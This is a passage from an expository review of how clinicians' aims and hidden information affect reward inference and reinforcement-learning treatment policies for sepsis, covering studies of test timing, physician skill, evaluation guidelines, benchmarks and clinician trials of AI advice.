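A sepsis dataset could pass the test and still mislead an analyst about clinicians' aims, because the test detects only private information that predicts the outcome. It would miss the refused drips in the earlier example, which were unrelated to prognosis.

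### What the timing of a blood test gives away

Clinicians who are worried about a patient may not write that down, but they often order a test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how informative such orders are, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 types of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, simply having an order on file was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later.

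One study compared two ways of predicting survival from tests that patients had had at least twice. The first used the results, and the second instead used the hour and day of the orders and the time between them. Both also used age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, at least one of the two predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%).

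The main example is the white blood cell count, which can be too high in an infection and too low when the bone marrow fails. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when the count was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. Survival also varied with the time since the previous test, from 78.9% for patients with a normal count after less than a day to more than 95% for those with an abnormal count after at least a year.

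The timing of a blood test can help predict survival without affecting it, because doctors rarely order a test at 4 am, or repeat one within a day, unless they think the patient is sick. Agniel and colleagues argue that such an order reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and physical examination, which usually aren't coded elsewhere in the record. Part of the link between hour and survival arises because most people who have blood taken at 4 am are already in hospital. Adjusting for the clinical setting weakened the link but did not remove it. The models were also deliberately crude, and one that included diagnoses and drugs would probably gain less from timing.

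The hour of a blood test is less informative in intensive care. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals usually collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the team's rounds three to four hours later. A test outside that routine is a better sign that clinicians are concerned. The review also describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels that came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often, although researchers first attributed it to the body clock.

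Sepsis researchers can easily lose track of when a test was done if they fill each gap with the last known value. A lactate measured ten minutes ago then looks the same as one carried forward from the night before. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez avoided this in their hypotension study by flagging new measurements. Such flags bring the state closer to what the clinician knew, but they don't identify the reason for the test. A doctor may repeat a lactate because the patient looks ashen, which is evidence of danger, or because the SEP-1 measure requires it, which mostly reflects protocol.

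### Skill or caution?

Doctors who see the same patients can differ in what they notice, how well they interpret it, and what they most want to avoid. Economists have tried to separate these differences by using outcomes as well as decisions. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studied 3,199 radiologists who read about 4.7 million chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

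Caution alone doesn't explain why some radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often than others. If radiologists differed only in how much they worried about missing a case, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis either catches pneumonia or is a false alarm. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more, counting a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. Those radiologists must have been reading the images less accurately.

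To measure caution and skill separately, the researchers built a model in which each radiologist receives a noisy signal of the patient's true condition. Skill is the correlation between signal and truth. Caution is a number, β, that says how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. (It is unrelated to the β of the noisy-choice model.) If the probability of pneumonia is p, a diagnosis is worthwhile when βp is greater than 1 − p, which gives:

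p > 1 / (1 + β)

The average estimate of β was 6.71, so the average radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 13%. β ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th, which corresponds to cut-offs of about 15% and 11%. Skill ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 over the same percentiles. Less skilled radiologists can confidently rule out pneumonia in fewer patients, so more patients stay above the cut-off. Skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

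An analyst who assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would have attributed the whole difference in their diagnosis rates to their values. Most inverse reinforcement learning studies of intensive care make a similar assumption when they fit one β and one set of inputs to every clinician.

Chan and colleagues needed patients to be assigned to radiologists more or less at random. X-rays generally go to whoever is on call, and the researchers checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their orders for signs that some radiologists received different kinds of patients. They found small imbalances across all 104 sites and negligible ones in a subset of 44. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more cases, and this pattern was even stronger in the subset. The researchers also needed missed cases to be discovered later, which happens because people with untreated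 pneumonia usually come back.

With these two ingredients, they could show that skill differs. To estimate β, they also had to assume that the signals follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that radiologists know their own accuracy and set their cut-offs accordingly. The figure of 6.71 is therefore less secure than the finding about skill. "Skill" here covers everything that makes the signal more accurate, so a radiologist who phoned the ordering doctor for the patient's history would look just like one who was better at reading images.

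### Untested patients who had heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) set out to distinguish doctors' errors from decisions based on private information. Using data from 246,265 emergency visits to one large American hospital, they trained a model on 16,405 patient characteristics to predict who would be found to have a blocked coronary artery if tested. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. Either the doctors had overlooked the risk, or they had seen something reassuring that was missing from the model's data.

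Many sensible decisions by doctors looked like mistakes in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study until they gave their model the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that doctors had seen but the model lacked. Without it, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors left untested would have produced 2,738 positive tests, about ten times the 266 that doctors actually found in the same held-out data. Only some patients had a tracing available. Among them, adding it lowered predicted risk for 97.5%, and for every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Few studies measure so directly the effect of leaving out a single item that clinicians use.

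The researchers therefore judged the doctors by what happened to untested patients instead of by the model's predictions. In the small highest-risk group (0.15% of untested patients), 15.6% had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days, well above the 2% risk at which common clinical rules call for considering a test.

Doctors might still have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail to treat. The researchers had already excluded patients who were 80 or older, had dementia or metastatic cancer, or were in hospice care. They also pointed out that doctors give an electrocardiogram to anyone they suspect has a heart problem, including patients who could not have an invasive procedure. Many of the high-risk untested patients never had an electrocardiogram, which suggests that their doctors did not suspect a heart problem.

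Differences between shifts provided further evidence. Clinicians test more on some shifts than on others, and the timing of a patient's chest pain doesn't depend on who is working. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a relative reduction of 32%. Across all patients, more testing made no significant difference to mortality.

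The same doctors also tested many patients who had little to gain. About 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life saved. Payment per test or fear of missing something could explain the overtesting, but neither easily explains why doctors also left high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudged the risks, partly by giving too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

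They could identify errors because they had settled the objective in advance, assuming that doctors accept the 2% threshold and would not knowingly leave someone above it untested. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that errors are limited and infers the objective. An analyst who let the objective vary freely could explain the untested patients as people whose heart attacks mattered less to their doctors. That explanation is hard to believe, but the testing decisions alone would not rule it out.

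### Could these designs work in intensive care?

Assignment to clinicians is probably the easiest condition to meet. In many units, one intensivist is responsible for all the patients for a week or so, and patients who arrive a few days apart can get different doctors for reasons unrelated to how ill they are. But it is risky to assume this, because a doctor who seems to favour aggressive treatment may just be picking sicker patients. Chang and Obermeyer (2020), in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, examined 294,915 emergency visits and found that doctors differed significantly in which patients they chose to see. Adjusting for those choices substantially changed the ranking of doctors by how intensively they treated patients.

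MIMIC is poorly suited to such a study because its caregiver field doesn't reliably show who made a decision. MIMIC also shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy, so researchers can't work out which patients were on the unit together or who was on duty. A hospital using its own records and staff rota would not have these problems.

Outcomes are a greater obstacle. Chan and colleagues could count misses because people with untreated pneumonia came back, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer could follow patients who had no test. Clinicians rarely leave a patient in severe shock untreated, and when they do, the patient may be in comfort care, so a death is weak evidence of whether the decision was a mistake. Responsibility is also spread across more people and decisions, since several doctors may adjust a vasopressor dozens of times during a stay, each starting from the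 situation the last one left, whereas a radiologist reads one image once.

The best candidate might be a single decision on which intensivists differ, such as when to add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine. Researchers could compare patients who reached that point under different doctors, but they would learn only about doctors' thresholds for one drug, far less than a full reward function.

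### Rewards from discharge summaries

Researchers can search clinicians' notes for what the clinicians knew, instead of inferring it from their decisions. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan and colleagues used discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. They matched summaries to 25,370 intensive care stays for sepsis in MIMIC-IV and had a large language model grade each one from 1 to 5.

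| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a sudden or possibly avoidable decline |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with a poor outcome or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with a partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries using the same scale. The model gave the same grade as a clinician 72.2% of the time, and two clinicians gave the same grade 73.6% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were by one grade. The model can therefore grade a summary about as well as a clinician can.

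To turn grades into a reward, Tan and colleagues compared patients in pairs. They add up a patient's rewards over the whole stay, R = Σ r(s, a), and use a standard formula for the probability that patient i had a better course than patient j:

P(i better than j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

The probability is 50% if the two totals are equal and 73% if i's total is higher by 1. A neural network adjusts r until patients with higher grades tend to have higher totals. The language model rates how much information each summary contains about sepsis treatment, from 0 to 1. A pair's weight is the difference between its grades multiplied by both ratings. A pair graded 5 and 2, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair graded 4 and 3, with both ratings at 0.5, has a weight of only 0.25.

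This kind of reward tolerates imperfect care and can also distinguish between survivors, whereas a reward for survival is the same for a patient who walks home and one who leaves on a ventilator.

The researchers then trained one policy on this reward and others on more conventional rewards, and measured how patients fared depending on how much their clinicians' treatment differed from each policy. They adjusted for age, severity, lactate and several other factors. The figures below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement between clinicians and the policy.

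| Policy | Odds of dying in hospital | Days alive without organ support in the first week | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on discharge summaries | 1.62 times as high | 0.84 fewer | 7.8 more |
| Trained on survival alone | 1.65 times as high | 0.62 fewer | 5.1 more |
| Random treatment | no clear change | 0.21 more | 4.2 fewer |

Tan and colleagues conclude that their policy matches the survival-based one on mortality and is more closely linked to recovery. They found a similar pattern in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam after retraining the policies there. They call these results associations, and the bottom row shows why that matters. Patients whose treatment departed further from the random policy came out of shock sooner, even though departing from random advice doesn't benefit anyone. A random policy recommends a middling dose on average, so the clinicians who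 disagree with it most include those giving little or nothing to patients who are doing well. Disagreement therefore partly reflects how heavily a patient was treated, as it did in the mortality plots that Gottesman and colleagues examined. The policy trained on summaries favours minimal treatment for less ill patients, so heavy treatment would count as disagreement with it, and heavily treated patients tend to recover more slowly.

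Confounding can also affect the reward, because r depends on the treatment as well as the patient's state. In the earlier invented table, 34% of patients given a helpful vasopressor died, compared with 18% of the rest, because doctors gave it to sicker people. Among pairs of one treated and one untreated patient in which only one survived, the survivor is the untreated patient 70% of the time. If the state omits severity, the formula fits that figure by making the reward for giving the drug 0.85 lower than the reward for withholding it. The learned reward would then penalise a drug that saves lives. Tan and colleagues found that their reward penalised higher doses of fluid and vasopressor in the less ill patients. This may reflect real harm from overtreatment or unrecorded reasons for giving more.

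Timing is the larger difficulty for inferring clinicians' aims. A doctor writes the discharge summary knowing how the stay ended, and the language model grades how well the stay went. The grade therefore reflects the outcome, but it counts for or against every order in the stay. For example, a doctor may give fluid on the first day to protect the kidneys, and the patient may die of a bleed on the tenth. The low grade then counts against the fluid, although giving it was a reasonable way to pursue a reasonable aim.

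The doctors who wrote the summaries didn't choose the scale either. Tan and colleagues ranked a prolonged death above a sudden one because a sudden death was more likely to have been avoidable. That ranking makes sense in a review of care quality, but many patients would reverse it. Under the instructions, a move to hospice or comfort care also strongly favours a 3 for a patient who leaves hospital alive, and any patient who dies in hospital gets a 1 or a 2. A summary may well record that a patient asked to stop treatment and died peacefully, but no grade allows for the possibility that the clinicians achieved what they and the patient wanted.

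Discharge summaries could be more useful as a source of missing facts than of grades. Tan and colleagues use them only to build the reward, and their policy receives 48 measurements and no text. A researcher could instead extract facts such as a refusal of dialysis or a family meeting and add each one to the state at the time it happened, so that the algorithm doesn't receive information from the patient's future. Discharge summaries often leave out these times, so daily progress notes would be better, but MIMIC-IV lacks them.

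### Asking clinicians for their reasons

Researchers can also ask clinicians about their decisions. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, clinicians discussed how they diagnose and treat possible pneumonia. One said they often treat "to cover in case it is pneumonia". Another described a patient with all the right risk factors for pneumonia caused by inhaling food or fluid, and said they would probably have treated her even if her X-ray had been clear.

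An antibiotic prescribed after a clear X-ray can look like a mistake in a database. The first clinician's explanation reveals a preference (better to overtreat than to miss a case), and the second's reveals information (the risk factors). The preference agrees with Chan and colleagues' estimate that radiologists regard a miss as several times worse than a false alarm. Interviews can't measure how strong the preference is, but unlike that estimate, they don't depend on a model of radiologists' signals.

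People do not always explain their own reasons accurately, especially afterwards. They may offer the textbook justification instead. The intensivist who reviewed the hypotension reward may have done this when he found a rationale for a surprising threshold. Invented cases, like those of Thoral and colleagues, remove any doubt about what the doctor knew, but no real patient is at stake.

A hospital could combine the strengths of both by asking for a short reason at the time of the order. Asking every time would annoy staff, who would soon click whatever was quickest, but a random sample would be enough. Suppose clinicians gave reasons for 100 randomly chosen changes of vasopressor dose, and 30 of those reasons involved something missing from the algorithm's state. The hospital could then estimate that private information influenced between about 21% and 39% of such decisions. Researchers could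 also check whether the inferred reward fitted these reasons.

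## What do the guidelines ask for, and do studies follow them?

Asking clinicians for their reasons is one way to answer the first question in the field's best-known guidelines. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) lists three questions for readers of any study that learns a treatment policy from past records. Three of its seven authors, Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, had developed the AI Clinician, which the same journal published in 2018. The paper cites the AI Clinician as an example of the method but does not apply the three questions to it.

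### Three questions for readers

Gottesman and colleagues first ask whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced the clinicians' decisions. To choose a vasopressor dose well, both a clinician and an algorithm would need to know about the patient's heart disease and the last 24 hours of treatment. They add that adjusting for such factors is hard for a single decision and much harder for a sequence of decisions.

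They then ask, "How big was that big data, really?" They measure this by the effective sample size, which for their own sepsis policy was a few dozen patients out of 3,855. The effective sample size is larger when a policy resembles current practice, so they expect the method to be more reliable for refining existing treatments than for discovering new ones.

The remaining question in the guidelines is whether the policy will behave as intended in use. Even with complete data and a perfect evaluation, a reward for blood pressure alone could produce a policy that gives harmful doses of vasopressor. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment have shifted. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so a sepsis policy learned from it now would be used after more than a decade of such shifts.

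### Staying close to clinicians

Gottesman and colleagues had already given more practical advice in a 2018 paper. They recommend working with clinicians to confirm that the data include the information that guides current practice, and having experts review the patient states and the reward as well as the finished policy. They also suggest finding out which features best predict disagreement between the policy and the clinicians.

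Above all, the guidelines advise researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians gave, and to prefer policies similar to the clinicians' own. An algorithm can't discover an excellent treatment in the records if no clinician tried it. But it may be able to identify the best decisions clinicians made, and so help others "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

Staying close to current practice also limits, but does not eliminate, the harm that private information can do. In the fluid example, the doctor gave fluid to 60% of patients, and 82% of all patients survived. Suppose a policy raises the share given fluid to 70%. An analyst with only the record would predict that survival will rise to 84%. But the doctor was already giving fluid to everyone without fluid overload, so the extra patients all have overload, and survival falls to 80%. Giving fluid to everyone would have lowered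 it to 74%.

A policy close to current practice can't correct an error that nearly all clinicians make. It also keeps their habits, including any withdrawal of treatment that the algorithm has mistaken for care of shock. And small changes usually bring small gains, which only large trials can confirm. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 21% to 16% needs about 1,900 patients. For a fall from 21% to 20%, it needs about 51,000, roughly fifty times as many as ARISE FLUIDS enrolled.

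### Policies that ignore the patient

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that many studies cannot show that reinforcement learning adds anything, because they leave out simple comparisons and measure success in different ways. They tested ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis patients: four from reinforcement learning, one that imitated clinicians, and five naive rules that ignored the patient's condition. Testing each policy with nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds required 17,550 evaluations.

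Some results in the table use a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside score of how ill a patient is. Reward scores nearer zero are better, and the clinicians' actual score was −4.39. The doubly robust method combines importance sampling with a model of future rewards.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment, in proportion to overall use | −3.78 | −0.30 |
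| Largest dose of both drugs for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Neither drug for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (reinforcement learning) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning (reinforcement learning) | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The policy that chose treatments at random scored highest in the experiment under importance sampling. Under the doubly robust method, every policy scored far higher than the clinicians, including the one that gave everyone the largest dose of both drugs. Testing these naive rules is useful because their absurd scores show that the evaluations are unreliable, whereas a researcher who had tested only the deep Q-network could have reported a success.

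The results also depended on the reward. The learned policies generally beat the naive ones when the reward was survival, but imitation won more comparisons than any of them when the reward was based on organ failure and lactate. Luo and colleagues recommend always including an imitation model and naive rules, and reporting results by patient group. They also removed the fluid given in the current four hours from the standard sepsis state, because it is part of the decision the algorithm is supposed to make.

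### A checklist and a ladder

Rhee turned the lessons of the stroke study into six steps in August 2026:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the training Q values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients before trusting importance sampling.
3. Calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result.
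4. Subtract each patient's predicted outcome from the reward, and see whether the gain survives.
5. Repeat the comparison with a method other than reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the result is stable across subgroups.

The second step would rule out most importance sampling in sepsis, where even policies very close to the clinicians' own keep too few patients. The third and fourth steps are weaker, given the problems with both calculations in the stroke study. A gain that disappears at the fourth step is unstable, but not necessarily confounded. Rhee derived the list from a single registry and says that it still needs testing elsewhere. (Rhee also credits the 2019 guidelines with seven pitfalls, but they contain only the three questions.)

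In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) puts more weight on the order of the work. The ladder has six rungs: formulating the problem, establishing what the records can reveal, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. A high score on past data reaches only the third rung. Zhao wants researchers to examine confounding before they optimise anything, instead of listing it as a limitation afterwards.

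Zhao also proposes that researchers complete an "evidence card" for each study, recording, among other things, who chose the reward, which confounders were unavailable when the decision was made, which policies they rejected, and the highest rung they reached. Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and should not choose one policy as the best. This is sound advice, but it comes from one author's narrative review, which has no counts of how many studies reach each rung.

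### Intervals for rarely given treatments

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) deals with treatments that clinicians rarely gave. It studies ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from MIMIC-III for testing policies on simulated patients. The benchmark has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which make 17,825 combinations. Its creators estimated what happens next only for the 2,238 combinations that clinicians had used more than 20 times, and had to invent what happens next for the others.

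By default, the software assumes that a rare treatment has the average effect of the treatments common in the patient's state. An alternative setting assumes that it is fatal. Under the default, 78% of patients survive if treatment is chosen at random, about the same as under the clinicians' policy. Under the alternative, survival is 1% with random treatment and 42% with the clinicians' policy. Survival under the clinicians' policy falls because, in nearly half of stays, the policy includes at least one treatment that is rare for the patient's state.

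Alif and colleagues recommend reporting both figures as the ends of an interval. Given the benchmark's other estimates, the lower end holds whatever the rare treatments do. The upper end holds only if the rare treatments are no better than the average common treatment. One policy is certain to beat another only if its lower end is above the other's upper end. For example, a learned policy restricted to common treatments had a survival rate of 0.803, and its unrestricted version had an interval from 0.705 to 0.802. The restricted version is better because its rate is just above that interval. If rare treatments might be better than common ones, the upper end rises to 0.838 and it is unclear which policy is better.

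Assuming no hidden benefit settled 46.3% of the comparisons where rare treatments mattered, and only 6.6% could be settled without that assumption. The assumption is especially doubtful for the clinicians' own policy, since a clinician may choose an unusual treatment because it suits an unusual patient. Without the assumption, none of the 19 policies in one comparison was certain to beat the clinicians.

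### What published studies report

The best evidence on compliance is a 2023 review by Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Komorowski is also an author). They found 79 studies published up to March 2023 that estimated the effects of treatments that change during an intensive care stay. Of these, 31 used reinforcement learning. The reviewers recorded whether each study mentioned its assumptions and whether its authors tried to check them.

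| Assumption | Not mentioned | Mentioned only | Check attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data include every confounder | 25 | 34 | 20 |
| Every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment | 54 | 5 | 20 |

Researchers can't verify the first assumption, but they can check the second against the data, though this is complicated for long stays. Even so, more than twice as many studies failed to mention the second as failed to mention the first. Only seven studies mentioned both, along with a third assumption, that a treatment has the same effect however a patient comes to receive it.

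Smit and colleagues found that studies using reinforcement learning omitted the assumptions more often than other studies did. Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies that used real patients' data, 13 plotted deaths against disagreement with the policy, a method that produces the same favorable curve for a random policy. Nine of those 13 used no other evaluation, and two more studies reported no evaluation.

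These counts measure what researchers wrote, not whether their assumptions were true. They also include studies from before 2019, so they can't show whether the guidelines changed anything. Later practice is mixed. In their 2026 sedation study, Romero-Hernández and Camara still relied on the link between agreement and mortality, though they acknowledged its limits. The 2025 vasopressin study did much better. It included test patients from other hospitals and calculated how much hidden confounding would overturn the result.

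Rhee applied the six-step checklist to three highly cited papers, including the AI Clinician, and found that none reported the first step. This test is harsh on the AI Clinician, which was published before the guidelines and used importance sampling, a legitimate alternative to fitted Q-evaluation. Its failure to report the effective sample size is more serious.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* audits the standard sepsis set-up with a check that is routine in epidemiology but rare in this field. The researchers estimated how likely each patient was to receive the treatments they got, and gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. If the estimates are right, groups that received different treatments should then have similar recorded measurements. With all 25 treatments, weighting made the groups in the test data more alike for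 only the first two four-hour steps, and less alike after that. With five fluid levels and no vasopressors, the improvement lasted four steps.

The researchers showed that two standard remedies for extreme weights seemed to restore the balance only because, over a long stay, they in effect remove the weighting. The failed check could mean that the model of clinicians' choices is wrong, or that there are too few patients for the check to work. In either case, researchers cannot use the check to support the published policies.

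### The question that no calculation settles

Researchers can compute nearly everything on these lists from the data they already have, including effective sample sizes, naive baselines and intervals, but not the answer to the first question in the 2019 guidelines. The check in the balance audit is described as a test for hidden confounding, but it can only compare recorded measurements. In the fluid example, every patient has the same recorded state, so the groups would balance perfectly even though the doctor withheld fluid from exactly those with overload.

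Intervals have the same limit. Alif and colleagues built a benchmark from Oberst and Sontag's simulator, where the true ranking of policies is known. With all the variables available, 7.5% of the rankings their method certified were wrong. The error rate rose to 43.7% when they hid the diabetes variable.

Even after a sensitivity analysis, someone who knows the ward has to judge whether there is a missing factor strong enough to explain away the result. Researchers could ask clinicians to list what they use when making the decision, check whether each item is in the algorithm's input, and publish the list, noting which items are missing. Reporting that the data omit the family's wishes and how the patient looks is more useful than reporting an E-value of 18.

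### Applying the guidance to inferred rewards

All of this guidance is for policies meant to improve outcomes. Researchers who infer clinicians' rewards need some of it too, though not always in the same form.

Studies that infer a reward from clinicians' decisions need to take the first question literally, because refusals and other reasons that are not confounders can also distort the inferred reward. The guidelines' wording, "all variables that influence decision making", suits this use better than it suits the purpose Gottesman and colleagues had in mind.

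Inverse reinforcement learning already fits the reward to clinicians' decisions, so following the advice to stay close to those decisions adds no safeguard. The researcher also cannot ignore treatments that clinicians avoided, because an inferred preference depends on what those treatments would have done.

Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 98% of patients in a given state and B to 2%, and 80% survive with A. With β at 10, the noisy-choice model implies that B is worth 0.39 less than A. If the analyst assumes that B works as well as A, clinicians appear to dislike B by 0.39. If the analyst assumes that B is always fatal, they appear to like it by 0.41, since otherwise they would almost never have used it. Researchers could infer the reward under both of the benchmark's assumptions about rare treatments and report only the preferences that keep the same sign.

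Luo and colleagues' advice on baselines is the easiest to apply to studies that infer a reward. Such a study should report how well its policy matches clinicians' decisions, and how well an imitation model, a reward with equal weights and a model given only the time match them. Yu and colleagues' ventilation study and Benac and colleagues' hypotension study show how informative these comparisons can be. Zhao's distinction between a recorded order and a delivered treatment also matters, because the order is better evidence of what the clinician intended, while the delivered dose determines what happens to the patient.

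In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher would calculate how much private information could explain away an inferred preference. In the fluid example with β at 10, a model that assumed no dislike of fluid predicted that 88% of patients would receive it, compared with 60% in the record. If 32% of patients had an unrecorded reason that ruled out fluid, and 88% of the others received it, the total would be 60% without any dislike of fluid. Clinicians could say whether that 32% is plausible, and researchers could measure the actual share by collecting reasons with a random sample of orders.

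Reward studies also need information that the guidance doesn't cover. For each decision, researchers would need to know the goal of care at the time and whether the clinician, the family or a protocol determined the choice. They should report the range of rewards that predict the decisions about equally well, instead of the single best one. They also need evidence about clinicians' aims from a source other than the decisions, because a trial that counts deaths can eventually test a policy but can't show whether a reward describes what clinicians wanted.

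## What happened when learned policies met clinicians and trials?

A learned policy can help patients only if clinicians act on its advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians from one large American hospital system think aloud as they used the AI Clinician's recommendations. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior group, and the rest were fellows or advanced practice providers. The researchers had rebuilt the policy from the records of 18,143 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and called it "Sepsis-AI" in case participants knew of the dispute over the original.

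Each clinician decided on treatment for four real patients, one without the policy's advice and three with it. The researchers chose moments when the policy disagreed with what clinicians had most often done. Clinicians made the same choice as the policy 33% of the time without advice and about 42% of the time with it, whether or not they saw an explanation. The 33% comes from only 24 decisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

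The advice may have unsettled some clinicians without persuading them to follow it. Decisions fully agreed with the attending physicians' majority view 63% of the time without advice and 50% with it. But only six of the 36 advised decisions that departed from that view fully matched the policy.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating, accepting some parts of the advice and changing or delaying others. One agreed to start a vasopressor, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give fluid too. Another wanted to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. If that clinician then gave the vasopressor, data grouped into four-hour steps would look the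 same as if the clinician had fully accepted the recommendation.

Agreement rates like these depend heavily on which cases are chosen. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes another experiment with the AI Clinician, using 24 patient scenarios. Experts picked half of the scenarios, including some where the policy's doses resembled the clinicians'.

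### What clinicians wanted to check at the bedside

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They mentioned raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart and shows whether more fluid would help, and looking at the heart and veins with ultrasound. Three wanted to know how ill the patient looked. One said a bedside check would supply "reliable, better quality data than the algorithm has available". Like the algorithm, the participants could not make these checks, because they had only the recorded data and a short, generic description of each case. The study therefore shows what clinicians say they rely on, but not how often this information would have changed their decisions.

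Some of the comments are also evidence about clinicians' aims. One participant described giving a quick dose of fluid and then watching for an hour or two to see whether it worked. The dose is partly a test, and Sivaraman and colleagues note that clinicians often described their goals as gathering information. The usual set-up for sepsis treats the recorded state as complete, so it assigns no value to learning more about the patient. An inverse method would have to attribute the small dose to something else, perhaps a general preference for small doses.

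Clinicians also objected to the form of the advice. The rebuilt policy based its fluid levels on the distribution of recorded doses, and one level was 75 ml over four hours, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours at a time. Eight expected the policy to follow the guidelines, and some dismissed it when it recommended vasopressors before fluid.

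Participants disagreed about what would make them trust the software. Some wanted a randomised trial. One would have been satisfied if the software agreed with their own decisions 95% of the time, because it could then run overnight without waking them. This criterion measures action matching, so a model that only copied this clinician's decisions would meet it.

### Advice that physicians improved on

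Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, ran a larger experiment with a different model. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar four-hour steps in MIMIC-IV, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest hospital death rate. With twelve possible treatments, each group has about eight examples on average. Small samples and confounding can therefore mislead the model, as they can the AI Clinician.

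In past data on 6,928 new patients, weighted importance sampling estimated the model's value to be significantly higher than the clinicians'. Its estimated value was lower than theirs, though not significantly, in two groups of patients, those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those for whom it rated very different treatments as plausible.

The researchers then tested the advice on such difficult cases. They recruited 228 American critical care physicians and gave each four to six written cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it for one case to see what physicians did unaided. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the model's output had already rated every possible treatment by how likely it was to help or harm the patient. The table gives the share of decisions in which physicians chose a treatment with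 the top rating.

| Advice shown | Top-rated treatment chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself and significantly better than physicians shown options to avoid. No kind of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

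The advice also seemed to affect how often physicians chose plans similar to the recommended one. The researchers placed treatment plans on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels and counted a plan as a neighbour if it differed from the recommendation by one level of one treatment. Physicians chose the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice. When the recommendation was poor, the share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, and neighbouring plans had the top rating far more often than distant ones. When the recommendation was good, the share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

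Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapt weak advice into better plans. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Their conclusion is plausible, but the increase after poor advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The fall after good advice is unsurprising, because physicians who adopt the recommended plan are no longer choosing its neighbours. The study also had only six cases, so the success of neighbouring plans depends a good deal on where the experts' preferred plans happened to lie on the grid.

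Advice could also do harm. When the advice listed good treatments among the options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing one of the listed options fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

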